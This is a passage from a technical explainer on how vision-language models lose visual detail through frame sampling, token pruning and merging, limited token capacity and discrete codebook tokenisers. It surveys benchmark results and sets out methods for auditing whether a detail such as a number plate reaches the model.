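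Each sampled frame also gets few tokens. Google's documentation lists 70 per frame by default and 280 at the high level, although its video guide gives slightly lower figures. At 70 tokens per frame, each token covers an area of about 172 × 172 pixels in a 1,920 × 1,080 frame.

A caller can raise the frame rate, but a long video may then exceed the context window. An hour of video at five frames per second and 70 tokens per frame takes 1.26 million tokens, which is too many for a one-million-token window. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a system in which the model chooses which parts of the video to load and can sample them at a higher rate. By Google's own figures, this improves quality by up to 7 per cent and uses up to 88 per cent fewer tokens. The model still has to choose where to look, and the frames, sound or transcript it has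 loaded so far may contain no trace of a brief event.

An audit of video perception has to vary both how long events last and when they begin. If a service samples frames on whole seconds and every test event begins on a whole second, the frames will capture every event, however brief.

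## Merging, pruning and compressing visual tokens

Each visual token adds to the time and memory a language model needs, so many systems reduce the number of tokens after the encoder has processed the image. *Glance, then Select* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that keep only one token in twenty. At that rate, Qwen3-VL would keep 118 of its 2,352 tokens for the street photograph from the first section, in which the number plate covers only two or three tokens before the reduction.

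### Learned queries

Flamingo (2022) and BLIP-2 (2023) summarise an image with a small transformer that has a fixed set of learned vectors, called queries. Flamingo's developers called this module a resampler, and BLIP-2's called theirs the Q-Former. All the encoder's vectors go in, and one new vector per query comes out, however crowded the image is. In its simplest form, the output for query k is a weighted average,

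$$u_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ki}\,W x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ are the encoder's vectors and W is a learned matrix. The weights $a_{ki}$ depend on how well each vector matches the query, and they add up to one. Real modules repeat this step over several layers.

If every vector appeared twice, each copy would get half the weight and the weighted average would stay the same, so the output doesn't directly reflect how many similar things there are. In practice, the vectors of two similar cars differ because the encoder also captures their positions and surroundings, but the module has to learn to preserve that difference. The output vectors also don't correspond to places in the image, so they keep information about position only if training rewards it.

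*Lost in Space* (2024) probed two resamplers and found little information about position, even in fairly easy tests such as matching an image to a caption that gives an object's location. Results improved when the resampler itself was trained further. The small number of vectors was therefore not the main obstacle, and the original training had probably done little to make the resamplers encode position.

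### Pooling and merging

Average pooling replaces each block of neighbouring tokens with their mean. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 tokens in a 24 × 24 grid, so averaging blocks of 3 × 3 leaves 64. If an item is confined to one token, that token has a weight of one ninth in the mean. Pooling preserves rough positions but can lose small items and the arrangement of things inside a block. Qwen3-VL's built-in 2 × 2 merge uses a trained network instead of an average, so it can preserve some of the differences between the four vectors it combines.

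Other methods merge tokens with similar vectors. This works well for sky or road, but it can also merge two identical windows and lose the count. *Beyond Attention Scores* (2026) reports results for one such method, ToMe, on LLaVA-1.5. Reducing the tokens from 576 to 128 lowered the score on POPE, the test of whether objects are present, from 87.0 to 62.8. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, the score fell from 58.2 to 49.1.

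### Pruning

Pruning keeps some of the original tokens and deletes the rest. FastV, a widely used method, prunes inside the language model. After an early layer, it ranks the visual tokens by how much attention they receive from the last token of the prompt and deletes the lowest-ranked ones.

In *Feather the Throttle*, Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024) found that this ranking favours the bottom of the image. When they deleted 75 per cent of the tokens after the third layer, the remaining tokens were on average 80.7 per cent of the way down the image. They trace this to the language model's position encoding, which weakens attention between distant tokens. The top of the image comes first in the sequence, so it is furthest from the end of the prompt. Pruning could therefore remove a number plate near the top edge solely because of its position.

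Ranking tokens by attention also has a practical drawback, because fast implementations of attention don't store the scores. Hao and colleagues instead rank tokens by how evenly activation is spread across each token's vector, reasoning that uninformative regions produce a few dominant values.

Methods that select by relevance compare each token with the question, so they may discard anything the question doesn't mention. They can also match the wrong thing. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bifocal* that a method scoring words separately may treat a red fire hydrant as a good match for "red shirt".

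Diversity-based methods ignore the question and look for tokens that differ from one another. DivPrune repeatedly adds the token with the largest distance

$$d_i = \min_{j \in S}\,\bigl(1 - \cos(x_i, x_j)\bigr)$$

from its nearest neighbour in the set S of tokens already chosen. This covers the scene well, but a second object that looks like the first gets a low score. Small text is also at risk. In one photograph that Wang, Zhao and colleagues examined, DivPrune kept one of the ten tokens that contained text. Choosing purely by relevance kept all ten but left little of the surroundings, which a model needs for counting.

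They therefore combine the two criteria. A small network estimates the share $p_i$ of the relevant evidence that lies in token i, and they pick the token with the largest $d_i(Np_i)^{0.25}$. On TextVQA, this kept at least one token from the area of the answer for 99.1 per cent of questions, compared with 80.2 per cent for DivPrune. Much of the benefit doesn't depend on the question. Before any retraining of the VLM, the combined rule scored 8.0 points higher than DivPrune, and a version without the question scored 5.5 points higher. The small network had evidently learned which parts of images people tend to ask about, especially text.

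| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned queries | All encoder vectors | A fixed number of new vectors | Position, number of repeated items |
| Pooling | Blocks of neighbouring tokens | One average per block | Small items |
| Merging by similarity | All tokens | One vector per group | Repeated items and their positions |
| Pruning by attention | All tokens and the prompt | The highest-ranked tokens | Whole regions that the ranking undervalues |
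| Pruning by relevance | All tokens and the question | The best matches | Anything the question doesn't mention |
| Pruning for diversity | All tokens | Tokens that differ from one another | Repeated items, small text |

If token selection depends on the question, so does the language model's visual input. An auditor who gets a correct answer about the car's colour can't assume the plate was also available to the model.

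### Losing track of position

Pruned models do especially badly at localisation, the task of drawing a box around the object a phrase describes. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Nüwa* with LLaVA-1.5 on RefCOCO. Accuracy was 58.3 per cent with all 576 tokens. With an average of 128 tokens, it was 10.3 per cent for FastV and 4.5 per cent for VisionZip, which prunes before the language model. Average pooling did better, at 23.0 per cent.

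VisionZip assigns the tokens it keeps positions in a very narrow range, so tokens from opposite ends of the image can appear close together. Huang and colleagues stretched the same tokens' positions back over the original range. Accuracy rose from 4.5 to 21.4, while scores on general question-answering benchmarks changed by less than two points. So VisionZip had kept some usable information about the objects but obscured where they were.

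Yin and colleagues used the correct answer to choose which visual tokens to keep. They tested several ways of reducing LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens to 144 and measured how often the predicted box was accurate on one part of RefCOCO. With all 576 tokens, accuracy was 64.5 per cent.

| The 144 tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Selected by relevance to the image and the question | 51.8 |
| All on the correct object | 39.1 |
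| 80 on the object, 64 original tokens spread evenly | 55.0 |
| 80 on the object, 64 copies of the image's average | 56.6 |
| 80 on the object, 64 averages of local areas | 63.0 |
| 144 averages of local areas | 44.6 |

Keeping only the object's tokens gave the lowest accuracy, even though the choice of tokens almost reveals the object's location. Adding 64 identical tokens, which contain no information about any particular place, raised accuracy by 17.5 points. The model apparently needs tokens across the whole image to locate the object, whatever those tokens contain. Replacing the identical tokens with local averages restored accuracy almost to its original level.

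### What benchmarks fail to notice

This damage barely lowers scores on most benchmarks. The table shows how much each score fell, as a share of the original, when Endo and colleagues used FastV's ranking to delete 75 per cent of the tokens after the third layer.

| Benchmark | Task | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VSR | Spatial relations | 0.1 |
| AI2D | Diagrams | 3.5 |
| TallyQA | Counting | 3.7 |
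| POPE | Presence of objects | 4.8 |
| GQA | Reasoning about scenes | 7.7 |
| TextVQA | Reading text | 42.0 |
| OCID-Ref | Localisation in clutter | 86.0 |
| RefCOCO | Localisation | 88.9 |

A model that has lost most of the upper part of an image can thus keep 96 per cent of its score on a counting benchmark. Information from the deleted tokens may already have passed to other tokens in the first three layers. Endo and colleagues tested this by deleting the same tokens before they reached the language model, and the scores barely changed. They conclude that many benchmarks don't require detailed vision. The vision encoder could still have mixed some information about the upper part into the tokens below, but this would hardly preserve fine detail.

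Withholding the image would not have exposed the problem, because scores on most of these benchmarks drop sharply when the model receives no visual tokens. The benchmarks therefore require some visual input, though evidently not much detail.

Earlier pruning studies had also reported much smaller losses on TextVQA because, unlike Endo and colleagues, they put text from a separate text-recognition system into the prompt. The model could then answer questions about a sign without reading it in the image.

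Newer studies find the same pattern. Yin and colleagues report that three methods, using a third of LLaVA-1.5's tokens, keep 93.9 to 98.1 per cent of its general performance but only 9.5 to 14.0 per cent of its localisation performance. In *When Text Matters* (2026), one method removed 90 per cent of the tokens from the newer LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. The model's score fell only from 55.8 to 51.8 on MMMU (exam questions with images), but from 86.6 to 20.6 on ChartQA (questions about charts).

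The effect of pruning on benchmark scores varies from one model to another. FastV lowered the POPE score of the model that Endo and colleagues used by only a few points, but *Beyond Attention Scores* reports a fall from 87.0 to 53.4 for LLaVA-1.5 after a similar cut. *Evading Visual Aphasia* (2026) looks at POPE questions about absent objects that often appear in similar scenes, and finds that pruned models fall back on what such scenes usually contain. The pruning method it proposes largely avoids this, scoring 84.8 per cent with 288 tokens, compared with 85.1 per cent for the full model.

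In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) found that removing tokens can weaken a model's internal support for the correct answer before the answer changes. An auditor with access to the model's probabilities could therefore detect a loss that accuracy doesn't show.

### Does shrinking the image work just as well?

If benchmarks require little detail, simply shrinking the image might do as well as an elaborate selection of tokens. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, compared the two on Qwen2-VL, which accepts images of different sizes. They tested four methods of pruning and merging on eight benchmarks. To remove a share C of the tokens by shrinking, they divided each side of the image by D, where

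$$\frac{1}{D^2} = 1 - C .$$

The table shows the average share of the original performance retained and the accuracy on ChartQA, which was 81.6 per cent before any reduction. "Best other" is the highest score among the four other methods.

| Tokens removed (%) | Average, shrinking | Average, best other | ChartQA, shrinking | ChartQA, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 65.0 | 66.9 |
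| 88.9 | 77.6 | 72.5 | 24.8 | 48.4 |
| 93.75 | 71.0 | 63.2 | 12.7 | 30.0 |
| 96 | 66.4 | 58.3 | 11.7 | 20.9 |
| 99 | 55.4 | 47.3 | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Shrinking the image had the better average at every level. It probably helps that the model was trained on images of many sizes but not on images with most of their tokens missing. On ChartQA, however, the best of the other methods beat it at every level. Charts contain small labels and large empty areas, so a method that deletes the empty areas can keep the labels at full resolution, whereas shrinking blurs everything equally.

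Liao and colleagues shrink images to find which questions require detail. With 75 per cent of the tokens removed, the four methods correctly answered 85 to 87 per cent of the questions that the model got right with the shrunken image, but only 50 to 54 per cent of those it got wrong, a difference that a combined score hides.

Simple baselines are generally hard to beat. *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (2025), which compares ten methods, reports that random pruning is surprisingly strong. In tests by Huang and colleagues, random selection kept 77.3 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's average performance, while FastV kept 78.3 per cent.

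More recent methods beat shrinking the image, but they require training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 model, on 14 benchmarks with 5 per cent of its visual tokens. Shrinking the image kept 72.7 per cent of the original performance, and DivPrune, the best training-free method, kept 71.3 per cent. Their combined rule kept 82.0 per cent without changing the model, and their full method, Glance-ETD, kept 91.6 per cent.

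Glance-ETD also changes the encoding. It first encodes the whole image at half its width and height, then re-encodes at full resolution the quarter that seems most relevant to the question. This reduces encoding time, which later pruning can't do because it starts only after the encoder has processed the full-resolution image. With 4K images, encoding took 2.64 of the 4.03 seconds before the original model began to answer.

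| Qwen3.5-4B | MMMU | POPE | TextVQA | DocVQA | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 51.3 | 89.9 | 80.5 | 94.6 | 79.4 |
| DivPrune, 5% | 46.3 | 77.4 | 49.2 | 32.1 | 21.7 |
| Combined rule, 5% | 46.1 | 84.8 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 36.8 |
| Glance-ETD, 5% | 49.6 | 88.2 | 76.3 | 82.6 | 48.1 |

The average was 91.6 per cent, but on InfoVQA, a set of questions about infographics, the best method kept only about 61 per cent of the original score.

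Training also helped when the rule for selecting tokens stayed the same. A version of the model trained to work with DivPrune kept 85.6 per cent of the original performance instead of 71.3, and its DocVQA score rose from 32.1 to 67.2. The trained version also blends the discarded tokens into the ones it keeps, so it receives somewhat more information. But part of the original loss probably occurred because the model had not been trained on sparse input, rather than because information was missing.

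### How much text a visual token can hold

Pruning studies test the limit by removing tokens. Another way is to keep the number of tokens fixed and put more into the image. DeepSeek-OCR suits this test because its developers built it to store long texts as images. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) reports that the model can recover more than ten text tokens for each visual token it receives.

Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, rendered English text as roughly square images and asked the model to transcribe them. The text came from novels, laws, economics, medicine, newspapers and letters. They shuffled blocks of it so that the model would have to rely on the image rather than its knowledge of language. However, each block from the novel they used, *Pride and Prejudice*, was a quarter of a chapter. The model could still predict many words from the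 ones before, or may have memorised whole passages, so the image alone may convey less than the results suggest.

The tests used square inputs with sides of 512, 640, 1,024 and 1,280 pixels. Each size gives the model a fixed number of visual tokens, with more for larger inputs. Error was measured as edit distance on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how many characters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the transcription.

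Errors increased in three phases, rather than steadily, as texts got longer. In what Zhuang and colleagues call the stable phase, short texts produced almost no errors. In the unstable phase that followed, some texts of a given length came out nearly perfect and others very badly. Beyond a further threshold, the error rose above 0.6 for practically all texts, and the model had collapsed. Larger inputs moved both thresholds towards longer texts. The type of text made little difference.

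#### Shifting the image by a few pixels

Zhuang and colleagues suspected that the unstable phase depended on how the grid of patches cut through the letters. They shrank images with high errors by 16 pixels per side, the width of one patch, and placed each on a blank canvas of the usual input size. They then moved the image across the canvas in two-pixel steps, had the model transcribe each version, and recorded the lowest error.

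For nearly all texts in the unstable phase, at least one position brought the error below 0.05, so the errors were reversible and the same number of tokens could convey the whole text. No position helped for collapsed texts.

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the information was present but misalignment made it inaccessible. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because moving the image produces new tokens, and the original ones may not have contained the missing letters. A probe on the original tokens would be a more direct test. Taking the best of many attempts would also correct errors that vary for reasons other than alignment. Users can't apply this remedy directly, because choosing the best transcription requires the correct text.

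#### Matching the size of the letters

Small letters can't fully explain the collapse. A longer text has to shrink more to fit the input, so Zhuang and colleagues controlled for letter size. They took 150 texts of under 5,000 characters and 150 of over 15,000, and pasted each onto a canvas of 3,584 × 3,584 pixels. After resizing, the letters were the same size in both groups, but the model still transcribed the short texts much better. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the limited capacity of the tokens.

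The limit may not be in the individual tokens, though. The short texts leave most of the canvas blank, but where there is text, each token covers as many characters as in the long texts. If the limit were how much each token can hold about its own area, transcription should fail for both short and long texts. The encoder may move some of the content into tokens for blank areas, which only the short texts have. Alternatively, the language model may fail to track its position in the long transcriptions, which are at least three times the length of the short ones. Qwen3-VL likewise found a smaller share of Shi and colleagues' targets when there were more of them.

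*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) shows how the same model's output worsened in one example as the amount of text on the page increased. With 2,500 text tokens, the transcription was almost perfect. With 3,000, the model invented part of the opening sentence, and with 3,500, it repeated a stock phrase that was nowhere on the page. With 8,000, it produced a fluent sentence about a placeholder for an image. A reader without the original might not recognise some of these outputs as errors.

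#### A formula for the limit

Zhuang and colleagues summarise their results with a measure of difficulty,

$$Z = w_0 + a\log V + \alpha\log G .$$

G is the load, the number of characters per visual token. V is the density, the number of lines of text that fit into the height of one patch. The constant $w_0$ depends on the input size, while a and α are the same for all sizes. Fitting the formula to results for different fonts and spacings gave a = 2.91 and α = 5.53. Doubling the load therefore raises Z by 3.8, and doubling the density raises it by 2.0.

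The model treats each transcription as either a success, with an average error of 0.03, or a failure, with an average error of 0.79. The probability of failure is $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-Z})$, so the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = 0.03\,(1-\pi) + 0.79\,\pi .$$

Zhuang and colleagues define the unstable phase as the range where this lies between 0.1 and 0.7. Solving for π gives 0.09 and 0.88, which correspond to Z = −2.3 and Z = 2.0. The difference is 4.3. If the number of tokens and the density stay fixed, only the length of the text can account for it, so

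$$\alpha\log\frac{N_{\text{collapse}}}{N_{\text{stable}}} = 4.3, \qquad \frac{N_{\text{collapse}}}{N_{\text{stable}}} = e^{4.3/5.53} \approx 2.2 .$$

By this calculation, the model collapses at about 2.2 times the length at which errors begin, whatever the size of the input.

But the density doesn't stay fixed when someone adds text in the same font. By the study's formula, V grows with the square root of the number of characters. This raises the exponent from 5.53 to α + a/2 ≈ 6.99 and lowers the ratio to about 1.85. Either way, a user who sees the first scattered errors can add little more text before the output becomes useless.

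The published values of $w_0$ don't give usable limits for particular images. For an input of 1,024 pixels and one line of text per patch, they imply collapse at about 6,000 characters per token, so a text of 15,000 characters would collapse only if the model had to fit it into two or three tokens.

To test whether the pattern holds for other models, Zhuang and colleagues fixed the input size for InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. They kept a and α from DeepSeek-OCR and refitted only $w_0$. The curves matched the points where errors began and where the models collapsed. When Qwen2.5-VL could process images at their original size, so that longer texts got more tokens, errors did not clearly increase with length. This fits the idea that the number of characters per token matters more than the total number of characters.

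The images contained only printed English text in one typeface. Zhuang and colleagues expect different thresholds for Chinese, which conveys more per character. Photographs have no obvious equivalent of a character count, and most questions about them require a few details rather than a complete transcription. The study therefore gives no estimate of how many cars or number plates a given number of tokens can represent.

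## Discrete image tokens from a learned codebook

Pruning and merging still leave the language model with continuous vectors. A discrete tokeniser replaces each vector with the number of a codebook entry. Developers mainly do this so that one model can both read and generate images. A language model writes text by choosing the next token from a finite list, and it can produce images the same way if the list includes image codes. The survey *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026) notes that discrete tokens are less common in models that only answer questions about images.

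### From vector to index and back

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced the method that most of these tokenisers build on. An encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors. For each vector z, the tokeniser finds the nearest of the K codebook entries $e_1, \dots, e_K$:

$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j \rVert^2 .$$

The index k is the token. A decoder turns the tokens back into an image by looking up the codebook entry for each index and producing pixels from the resulting grid.

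Suppose the codebook has the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the encoder gives (0.9, 0.2) for a patch showing a 7 and (0.8, −0.1) for the same patch showing a 1. Both vectors are nearest to the first entry, so both patches become the same token, which doesn't record which digit the patch showed.

The lookup causes a problem in training, because a small change in z usually leaves k the same and so gives the encoder no signal about how to improve. Van den Oord and colleagues get around this by passing the decoder's gradient straight to the encoder, as if the lookup had not happened. For one vector, the loss is

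$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(x \mid e_k) + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z] - e_k \rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert z - \mathrm{sg}[e_k] \rVert^2 ,$$

where sg marks a value that training treats as a constant. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image x. The second moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's vector, and the third, with β = 0.25, keeps the encoder's vector close to the entry. Nothing in this loss refers to questions about the image. A digit that covers a few pixels contributes very little to the reconstruction term, even if it is the only thing a user wants to know.

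A codebook is a fixed vocabulary, like a detector's list of classes, but its entries are learned in training, have no names and describe small areas of the image. *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* examined five tokenisers and found that their codes mostly correspond to parts of objects. A jellyfish on a beach therefore gets tokens even if nobody has ever labelled a jellyfish. The codebook is more restrictive than the detector in another way, because it keeps only an index in place of the encoder's vector, whereas models built on a detector also received a feature vector for each box.

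### What 13,312 bits can distinguish

Chameleon, a 2024 model from Meta, processes text and image codes in a single sequence. Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), whose *MoMa* builds on it, report that its tokeniser turns an image of 512 × 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Choosing one of 8,192 entries takes 13 bits, so the whole image takes

$$1{,}024 \times \log_2 8{,}192 = 13{,}312 \text{ bits},$$

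or about 1.7 kilobytes. The raw pixels take 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 bytes, about 470 times as much.

The tokeniser can therefore distinguish at most $2^{13{,}312}$ images, a number with about 4,000 digits. This is far more than the number of photographs people will ever take, so the limit doesn't force any two real photographs to have the same tokens.

The tokens' capacity doesn't show which differences between images are lost. Suppose someone crops a 512 × 512 area around the number plate in the street photograph, at the original resolution. The plate covers at least 30 tokens, which can carry 390 bits, while seven letters and digits need only about 36. The plate number would easily fit, but the tokeniser may have learned to use that capacity for the shade and texture of the metal instead.

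In *Beyond Words*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also show that tokenisers with the same number of codes can differ in how accurately they reconstruct images. They trained tokenisers on about 11 million images of documents and other text. A conventional codebook with 8,192 entries reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a measure of how closely the decoded pixels match the originals) of 29.1 decibels, while their own tokeniser reached 34.0 with the same number of codes. Their tokeniser replaces each of 13 numbers with its sign, plus or minus, which gives $2^{13}$ = 8,192 combinations without a stored list of entries. It also has an extra transformer, so the signs may not explain the whole gain.

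A version with 65,536 codes had a lower PSNR, 30.6, than the version with 8,192, but did better on a measure of overall realism. It used only 17 per cent of its codes, or about 11,000, while the smaller version used 73 per cent, or about 6,000. Having eight times as many codes therefore added less than one usable bit per token.

### Text and faces after decoding

To measure what tokenisers keep, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *TokBench*, encoded and decoded images, then checked whether text and faces were still recognisable. The text set has 6,000 images of street scenes and documents, with 76,126 pieces of text, nearly all single words. A text-recognition program had read every piece correctly in the original images, so later errors come mainly from the processing. After decoding, a reading counted as correct only if it matched the text exactly, including capital letters. As a baseline,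 Wu and colleagues resized the images without encoding them.

The table gives the percentage of text still read correctly in images of 512 × 512 pixels. The continuous tokenisers come from image generators. They compress images into vectors without a codebook and differ from the vision encoders in most VLMs.

| Tokeniser | Type | Token side (pixels) | Small text | All text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
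| Resizing only | None | None | 92.5 | 96.5 |
| Chameleon | Discrete | 16 | 0.6 | 11.6 |
| LlamaGen | Discrete | 16 | 0.7 | 15.0 |
| UniTok | Discrete, several codebooks | 16 | 17.3 | 50.1 |
| LlamaGen | Discrete | 8 | 12.1 | 52.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Continuous | 8 | 16.5 | 56.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Continuous | 8 | 70.3 | 87.6 |

Chameleon's tokeniser made almost nine tenths of the text unreadable at the image size it was built for. The codebook is not the only cause, since Stable Diffusion XL has no codebook and did little better than the best discrete tokenisers in the table. A test on video frames isolates the codebook's effect better by comparing two versions of the Cosmos tokeniser, one discrete and one continuous, with the same design and compression. With the shorter side at 256 pixels, 88.1 per cent of the text was readable after resizing alone, 45.4 per cent after the continuous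 version and 30.1 per cent after the discrete one. Compressing the video into a small grid of vectors did more damage here than replacing those vectors with codes.

Adding text-rich images to the training data helped much less than using smaller tokens. Wu and colleagues trained a tokeniser with 16-pixel tokens on ImageNet, and 3.0 per cent of the text survived. Adding 230,000 images rich in text raised this to 3.9 per cent. Using 8-pixel tokens instead, which quadruples the number of tokens, raised it to 26.0 per cent without any added images.

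Wu and colleagues measured the similarity between the feature vectors that a face-recognition network computes for faces before and after encoding, where 1 means identical. At 256 × 256 pixels, the average similarity was 0.93 after resizing, 0.76 for FLUX.1-dev, 0.35 for UniTok and 0.18 for Chameleon. Chameleon probably keeps more at its usual 512 pixels.

Some codebooks preserve text much better than Chameleon's. *VTBench* (Lin, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested tokenisers on 100 film posters with short slogans and 100 images of research abstracts in small print. Google's Gemma 3 model transcribed each image before and after encoding, and the error was the share of characters that changed. Chameleon's error was 0.58 on posters and 0.72 on abstracts. VAR, a discrete tokeniser that encodes the image at several scales, also takes 512-pixel images, and its errors were 0.19 and 0.13. Infinity,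 a discrete tokeniser for 1,024-pixel images, had errors of 0.04 and 0.002, about the same as FLUX.1-dev at that size.

Ordinary measures of image quality can miss such differences. In TokBench at 1,024 pixels, Chameleon had a PSNR of 22.3 and the tokeniser OmniTokenizer only 15.3, yet 53.5 per cent of the text was readable after reconstruction by OmniTokenizer, compared with 23.5 per cent for Chameleon. An error in overall colour or contrast lowers PSNR without making text harder to read, while a small break in a stroke can turn one letter into another with little effect on PSNR.

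The choice of test images matters too. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) argues that TokBench's text is too sparse and too large because it uses street scenes. That is only partly right, because four of TokBench's eight sources contain receipts, infographics or scanned documents. But TokBench does leave out the smallest text, and it scores words one at a time. The report instead proposes about 3,000 English and Chinese pages, from newspapers to exam papers, and compares transcriptions of the whole page.

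### Answering questions from codes

Reconstruction tests don't measure how well a model answers questions from the codes. The *Kelix Technical Report* (2026), from the video company Kuaishou, compares models on several benchmarks. In the table below, OCRBench scores are out of 100, and Qwen2.5-VL is the only model that can't generate images.

| Model | Form in which it reads images | MMMU | ChartQA | TextVQA | OCRBench |
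|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3, 8B (2024) | Discrete | 31.6 | Not given | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| X-Omni, 7B (2025) | Discrete | 47.2 | 81.5 | 77.4 | 70.4 |
| Kelix, 8B (2026) | Discrete | 54.1 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 86.7 |
| Janus-Pro, 7B (2025) | Continuous | 41.0 | 25.8 | 45.6 | 59.0 |
| Manzano, 30B (2025) | Hybrid | 57.8 | 89.0 | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B (2025) | Continuous | 58.6 | 87.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 |

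The *Kelix Technical Report* lists Janus-Pro as discrete, but DeepSeek's Janus models use a codebook only to generate images. They process input images through a separate continuous encoder, so Janus-Pro's low scores on text are not evidence against codebooks. The scores do show that having a separate encoder doesn't guarantee that a model reads text well.

Unlike earlier discrete models, Kelix gives each patch eight codes. A single code from a list of 65,536 carries 16 bits, while the vector it replaces takes up about 2 kilobytes, some of it redundant. Kelix projects each vector into eight smaller spaces and looks up a code for each space in a separate list of 8,192 entries. The lists still contain 65,536 entries in total, but the eight codes carry 13 bits each, or 104 bits together. Kelix adds up the eight resulting vectors and passes the sum to the language model, so the sequence gets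 no longer.

The Kelix report's figures only partly support its conclusion that discrete tokens are no longer the bottleneck in understanding images. Kelix matches Qwen2.5-VL on OCRBench but trails it by 3.5 to 4.5 points on the other three benchmarks in the table. The two models have different language models and training data, so neither the match nor the deficits can be attributed to the codes. A fair test would train the same model on the same data, once with the codes and once with the original vectors.

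*LongCat-Next* (2026), from Meituan, increases the capacity in another way. Its tokeniser looks up a code, subtracts that code's entry from the vector, looks up another code for the remainder, and repeats this several times. In the earlier example, the first lookup leaves a remainder of (−0.1, 0.2) for the 7 and (−0.2, −0.1) for the 1, and a second codebook could give these remainders different codes. Meituan reports that the model outperforms a Qwen3-VL model of comparable size on visual benchmarks.

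*LongCat-Next* also defines what a set of codes z would have to achieve. For any question q about an image I, the probabilities of the answers A should be nearly the same given the codes as given the image:

$$P(A \mid z, q) \approx P(A \mid I, q).$$

This standard is demanding. If the photographs with the 7 and the 1 have the same codes, at least one of them fails it when someone asks about the last digit. Benchmarks can only test the standard on the questions they contain, and many of those can still be answered correctly after heavy pruning of visual tokens.

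Discrete models may also be weak partly because their codes are hard to use. *Unified Multimodal Understanding via Byte-Pair Visual Encoding* (2025) merges codes that often occur together into single tokens, much as text tokenisers merge letters into word pieces. Merging adds no information about the image, yet the resulting model came closer to the performance of continuous models than earlier discrete models had. If the merging caused the improvement, the earlier models had failed to use information they already received.

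Not all recent work on discrete tokenisers claims to match continuous vectors. *MoETok* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model using its tokens is competitive with larger discrete models. *Wave-Particle (Continuous-Discrete) Dualistic Visual Tokenization for Unified Understanding and Generation* (2025) argues that purely discrete tokenisers are simpler but perform poorly, and proposes combining discrete and continuous forms.

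### What decoding shows an auditor

Discrete codes make it easy to check whether a detail reached the language model. An auditor can encode two photographs that are identical except that one shows a 7 and the other a 1, then compare the two lists of whole numbers. If the lists match, the language model received no information about which digit was shown. With continuous vectors, the two encodings would almost always differ, and the auditor would have to judge whether the difference was large enough to matter.

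If the lists differ, the auditor can decode both. A tokeniser trained to reconstruct images already has a decoder, whereas an auditor of an ordinary vision encoder has to train one. If the decoded plates end in 7 and 1 respectively, the codes carry the digit, though the language model may still fail to use it.

A single decoded image is much weaker evidence, because a decoder can supply detail that the codes don't contain. Van den Oord and colleagues compressed views of a simulated 3D environment into three codes of 9 bits each. The 27 bits were enough to recover much of the room's layout, but a network filled in plausible wall textures. *OCR-VQGAN* (2022) reports that a tokeniser adapted to scientific figures redraws photographs in its own "figure style", with smoother textures and more prominent text. The decoder might likewise have supplied a sharp 7 on a decoded plate. The paired test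 would expose a decoder that always drew a 7, because its output would be wrong for the photograph with the 1. If the decoder involves random sampling, the auditor can also decode the same codes several times and distrust any detail that changes.

Gemma 3, which transcribes the decoded image, can also add text that isn't in it. When Lin, Geng and colleagues translated their abstracts into Chinese, the error for Chameleon was 1.97. The error can exceed 1 only if the transcription of the decoded image is longer than that of the original, so Gemma 3 must have added a great deal of text.

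A detail missing from the decoded image may still be in the codes, and a language model trained on them might extract it. This matters most for tokenisers that never learned to reconstruct pixels. Kelix's codes come from training on questions and text, and according to the *Kelix Technical Report*, a simple decoder can't turn such codes into an image. Kelix instead uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. This model receives the language model's internal states rather than the codes themselves, so its images are poor evidence of what the codes contain.

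Checking that the test images include every code in the codebook is far too easy a test of an audit's coverage. *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* found that nearly all of a tokeniser's codes appear within the first 100 images of a dataset, but that new pairs of neighbouring codes keep appearing at an almost steady rate as the number of images grows.

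## Finding where visual information is lost inside a model

Auditors of a model that uses continuous vectors look for a detail at several points along its path through the model, because there is no list of codes to compare. Suppose researchers train a probe at each point to tell photographs of a number plate ending in 7 from otherwise identical ones ending in 1. The table gives accuracies, in per cent, for three invented models. Guessing would score 50.

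| Where the probe reads | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch vectors | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Encoder output | 56 | 96 | 96 |
| Connector output | 55 | 57 | 95 |
| Middle of the language model | 55 | 56 | 94 |
| The model's own answer | 52 | 53 | 54 |

The digit becomes unreadable in model A's encoder and in model B's connector. In model C it stays readable, but the answers hardly depend on it, so the problem is in the language model. Real results are rarely this clear, because every figure also depends on how the researchers read the vectors.

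### Probes

A linear probe calculates the probability of each label from a vector h as

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

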